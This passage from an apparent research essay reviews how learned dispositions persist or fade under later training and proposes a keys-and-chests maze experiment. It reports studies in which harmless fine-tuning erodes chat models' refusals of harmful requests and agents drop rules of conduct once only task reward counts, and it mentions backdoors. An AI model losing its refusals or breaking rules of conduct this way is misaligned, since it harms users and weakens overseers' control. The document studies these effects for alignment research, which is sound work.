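Pressure can also come from examples unrelated to the disposition. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, took 15,000 harmless instruction examples and measured the size of the gradient each produced in a chat model. They fine-tuned copies of the model on 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. Afterwards they measured how many harmful requests each copy answered, and how consistently it kept refusing when they shifted its weights in random directions.

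| Examples used | Harmful requests answered, Qwen2.5 | Harmful requests answered, Llama 3.1 | Safety margin kept, Qwen2.5 | Safety margin kept, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Near-median gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% | 83% | 88% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 73% | 78% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% | 62% | 72% |

In a separate comparison that included a third model, training on examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, though the models learned slightly less.

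The examples were harmless, so refusing dangerous requests apparently cost nothing on any of them, but the damage to refusals still varied more than fourfold in Qwen2.5. In the calculation above, the choice of examples changed the rate of accidental damage, *a*, and left the cost at zero. Gradient size may not fully explain the variation. The examples with the largest gradients tended to call for very short answers, unlike these models' normal writing, and a model that learns to reply in a few words may lose its usual way of refusing. Bach and colleagues also found that capping the size of the gradients was not enough to prevent the damage, so the kind of example seems to matter too.

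### Agents whose old conduct stops earning reward

Experiments with small agents can control the reward for each action. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In one set of situations, people always reward following the rule. After the agent has learned this, it moves to a sandbox that rewards only the task. The paper examines how long the agent keeps following the rule there.

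They begin with an idealised learner that counts how often each action has earned reward. Starting from one imaginary success for each action, after *h* rewards for following the rule and *n* rewards for the task, it breaks the rule with probability

(1 + *n*)/(2 + *h* + *n*).

This reaches one half when *n* equals *h*, so undoing the rule takes as much experience as teaching it did. The first violation comes much sooner. If someone checks one decision each time the situation comes up, a violation becomes more likely than not after 4 checks for *h* = 10, after 12 for *h* = 100 and after 37 for *h* = 1,000. Teaching the rule a hundred times as much delays the first violation only about ninefold.

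By contrast, a learner that forgets can lose the rule quickly, however long it followed it before. If each new experience moves it a tenth of the way towards the action that has just earned reward, it breaks the rule at least half the time within seven sandbox experiences. Gradient descent in the toy model resembles this learner more than the counting one, because it also removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error at each step.

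Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks, giving each about 139 experiences of every situation before the sandbox. Some networks learned to predict which action would earn reward, and others learned to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained only on the newest experience, while others used *replay*, meaning they kept training on stored experiences.

| What the network learned | With full replay | Without replay |
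|---|---|---|
| To predict the rewarded action | breaks the rule 12% of the time after 21 sandbox experiences | over 97% after 3.5 |
| To repeat its rewarded actions | 0% after 21 | 100% after 10 |

The sandbox never rewarded following the rule, so following it was equally costly for all of these networks. Yet the rule survived completely in one case and vanished in another, so a disposition does not need a low cost to survive.

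Replay mixes earlier experiences into the network's training data. Of the 160 stored experiences of a situation, 139 (87 per cent) still favour the rule, so giving it up would raise the loss on that mixture, even though the sandbox alone would never penalise doing so. Replay therefore helps preserve the rule, much as mixing two kinds of data preserved a planted philosophy better than training on them one after the other. Ordinary fine-tuning usually includes little or none of the earlier data, so the networks without replay are the closer comparison.

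These results concern the depth of earlier training and the memory of it, and the experimenters did not vary the cost of following the rule. Brennan and colleagues cite related work on populations of agents, in which costly aligned behaviour disappears unless selection keeps rewarding it. But selection among copies of an agent is a different process from gradient descent on a single network.

### Old goals that later training leaves alone

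Brown and Young trained maze agents in two stages. The agents kept valuing features of their first goal, such as its colour, when those features were missing from the second stage. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and updating the values with a simplified version of RL. In this model, training on a new goal changes values only along a direction set by that goal's features, and it stops once the agent values the new goal highly enough. As a result, much of the old value remains.

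Across all 298 agents, including some trained in a single stage, this model predicted choices with an average error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. The error rose to 0.204 when the model used only the last stage, but only to 0.153 when it left out the order of the stages. When later training does not involve an old goal, that goal can apparently influence choices nearly as much as a recent one.

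The model also covers the case where a *distractor*, an object that earns nothing, appears beside the goal. Training then lowers the value of the distractor's features by an amount that depends on how often the agent goes to it. Putting the old goal into the second stage as a distractor would expose a previously unexposed valuation. In these mazes each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward and reaching the goal adds 1, so a two-step detour to the old goal would lose 0.2. That is a hundred times the relative loss from a detour to a key in the unlocked-chests example. A direct penalty for touching the old goal would let experimenters set the size of the loss without changing the rest of the maze.

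Old values might also last because the network has become worse at learning. Brown and Young connect their results with work by Nikishin and colleagues on the outsized influence of early experience in deep RL, often called *primacy bias*, and with studies in which networks gradually lose their ability to adapt. Such a network would keep a habit that loses a lot of reward as well as one that loses little. To rule this out, an experiment would need to check that the agent still learns something new at a normal speed.

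### How closely language models match the case of the keys

The agent that still seeks keys once needed them to open chests. It would probably give up a little reward to get one, and nothing else it does has to depend on seeking them. Few of the dispositions researchers have studied in language models are like this.

A backdoor is a conditional response that may never have been useful for anything, whereas a valuation implies roughly how much an agent would give up to get something. An agent that values a key at 0.05 should accept a detour with a penalty of 0.02 and refuse one with a penalty of 0.1, if it can predict the penalties. The maze agents' dispositions are closer to valuations, because a single score per object predicted most of their choices between pairs of objects. Counting how often a backdoor appears doesn't show how a model would make such trade-offs.

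Tendencies from pretraining may survive because they were learned from so much data, regardless of how much they hurt performance during fine-tuning. A preference for keys could be deeply learned too, but the experimenters would know exactly how much training produced it and could vary that amount.

Models usually learn refusals and political stances from examples or comparisons that favour them directly, so they need not have learned them as a means to something else. A closer match would be a habit that a model learned during RL as a means to reward. For example, a language model might learn to check its arithmetic by hand because this helps it reach correct answers, which earn reward. If its developers then gave it a reliable calculator, the checks would no longer improve its answers, but they would add only a few words.

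Reward models complicate the comparison further, because developers often use a reward that another model has learned from people's judgements. Marklund and colleagues point out that common ways of learning such a reward tend to assign reward to situations from which a person expects good results later, even when nothing good has happened yet. A reward model of this kind might continue to reward checking by hand after the calculator arrived. The habit would then persist because training still rewarded it, so its survival would not be evidence that its low cost had preserved it.

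In small agents, the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates future reward, learn from different errors. An extra key could be worth almost as much as a chest while the chests were locked and keys were scarce, but it is worth nothing once they are unlocked. If the critic still adds 0.9 for a key, its squared error is 0.81, even though fetching that key wastes only 0.002 of the reward. Training therefore pushes much harder to correct the critic's estimate than to correct the actor's habit.

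The critic's outdated estimate could also support the habit for a while. Many RL methods use the critic's estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. If the critic overvalues keys, picking one up can look better than expected, so the actor may keep collecting them until the critic improves. After that, the actor could still collect keys out of habit, even though no part of the agent predicted any benefit.

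Many language models have no separate critic during RL, so researchers could not look there for an outdated value. A language model can also respond to a penalty it reads about. If its instructions mention a penalty for every unnecessary check, it might stop checking immediately, with no change to its weights, and start again when the penalty is gone. Its behaviour alone would then show whether it had understood the instructions, but little about whether training had changed what it valued.

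### An experiment that varies the cost of a key

None of the studies above trains an agent to use something as a means to a goal, makes that thing useless, and then varies how much reward the agent loses by still seeking it, while holding exposure and earlier training fixed. Such an experiment may exist, because the search for these comparisons covered only a small part of the large literature on deep RL under changing rewards and left its queries on changed rewards, primacy bias and agents that collect keys unfinished.

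Experimenters could test this in the maze game with keys and chests. They would first train agents in mazes where the chests are locked, saving copies after 1, 3 and 10 million steps. They would then unlock the chests and train every copy further. In the new mazes, each key would lie on one of two equally short routes to a chest. Collecting it would take no extra steps, so the only penalty would be the amount the experimenters subtract from the reward.

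They would vary three things separately:

| What they vary | Levels |
|---|---|
| Charge for each key | 0, 0.002, 0.02, 0.2 |
| Share of mazes that contain a key | 0, 1%, 10%, 100% |
| Length of training with locked chests | 1, 3 and 10 million steps |

The charge makes no difference when there are no keys, so there are 13 conditions at each length of earlier training. With ten agents in each condition, the second stage would need 390 runs. Brown and Young trained 298 agents, with 3 million steps in each stage, so the scale is realistic. They used one random seed for each agent, but ten would be better here. If the reward from a maze has a standard deviation of about 1 for unrelated reasons, even an average over 250,000 mazes has a standard error of 0.002, as large as the smallest charge, so individual runs at that charge could easily drift the wrong way.

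Some of the conditions would test whether loss impact is the right measure. For an agent that always takes the key, a penalty of 0.2 in 1 per cent of mazes, 0.02 in 10 per cent or 0.002 in every maze averages 0.002 per maze. If only loss impact matters, the habit should last equally long in all three conditions. The optimiser could affect this result, because Adam can partly compensate for small gradients, so it would be worth repeating part of the experiment with plain gradient descent.

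Training length is also an imperfect measure of how deeply an agent has learned a habit. Before unlocking the chests, the experimenters should record how strongly each copy prefers the key, in log-odds as well as percentages. As with the backdoors, preferences that differ greatly in log-odds can all be close to 100 percent.

Many reinforcement learning methods add a small reward for keeping choices varied, and the experimenters could mistake its effect for a surviving disposition. Brown and Young give this *entropy bonus* a weight of 0.01. If the choice of route were a single decision, an agent with that bonus and a penalty of 0.002 for taking the key would eventually take it 45 per cent of the time, whatever its history. To find out how much of the behaviour comes from earlier training, the experimenters need control agents that learned the same mazes with unlocked chests and never had a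 use for keys. These controls would also show how quickly an agent learns to use keys for the first time.

At regular intervals, they would measure:

- **Choice:** how often the agent takes the route with the key in new mazes, and how many extra steps it will walk to reach a key when there is no equally short route.
- **Internal value:** how much the critic's estimate rises when a key is added to the agent's inventory and everything else stays the same.
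- **Relearning:** how many steps the agent needs to use keys well again after the experimenters lock the chests, compared with the controls.

The claim would gain strong support if, at each level of exposure and earlier training, the preference for keys lasted longer when the charge was smaller. Halving the charge should roughly double the preference's half-life, until the charge is so small that accidental damage limits the half-life instead. Runs with no charge would show that limit.

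If the preference disappeared quickly, and equally fast, at every charge from 0 to 0.2, the claim would fail for this agent, and accidental damage would be the likely explanation. The claim would also fail if the preference lasted a long time regardless of the charge. The agent might then be taking the key so consistently that it never discovers how much reward the other route gives, or it might have lost some of its ability to learn. Forcing it to take the other route occasionally would distinguish these two possibilities.

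The three measures could also give different results. A high penalty might stop the agent from taking keys without affecting how fast it relearns to use them. The size of the penalty would then determine whether the old behaviour shows, but the machinery behind it would remain at any penalty. That would undermine the argument that the machinery survives because there is little pressure against it, since it would survive strong pressure too. If the critic's estimate quickly became accurate at every penalty while the agent kept taking keys, the result would support the claim that habits with a low penalty last, but not the claim that outdated valuations do.

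In a language-model version of the maze experiment, researchers could reward a model for correct arithmetic until it routinely checked its work by hand, then give it the calculator and subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for each check the calculator made unnecessary. An automatic test of the final answer would replace the learned reward model, and the instructions would not mention the penalty. Researchers could then separately vary the size of the penalty, the share of problems that allow a check and the length of the earlier training, as in the maze. The control is harder to provide because a pretrained model has already read many examples of people checking their arithmetic.
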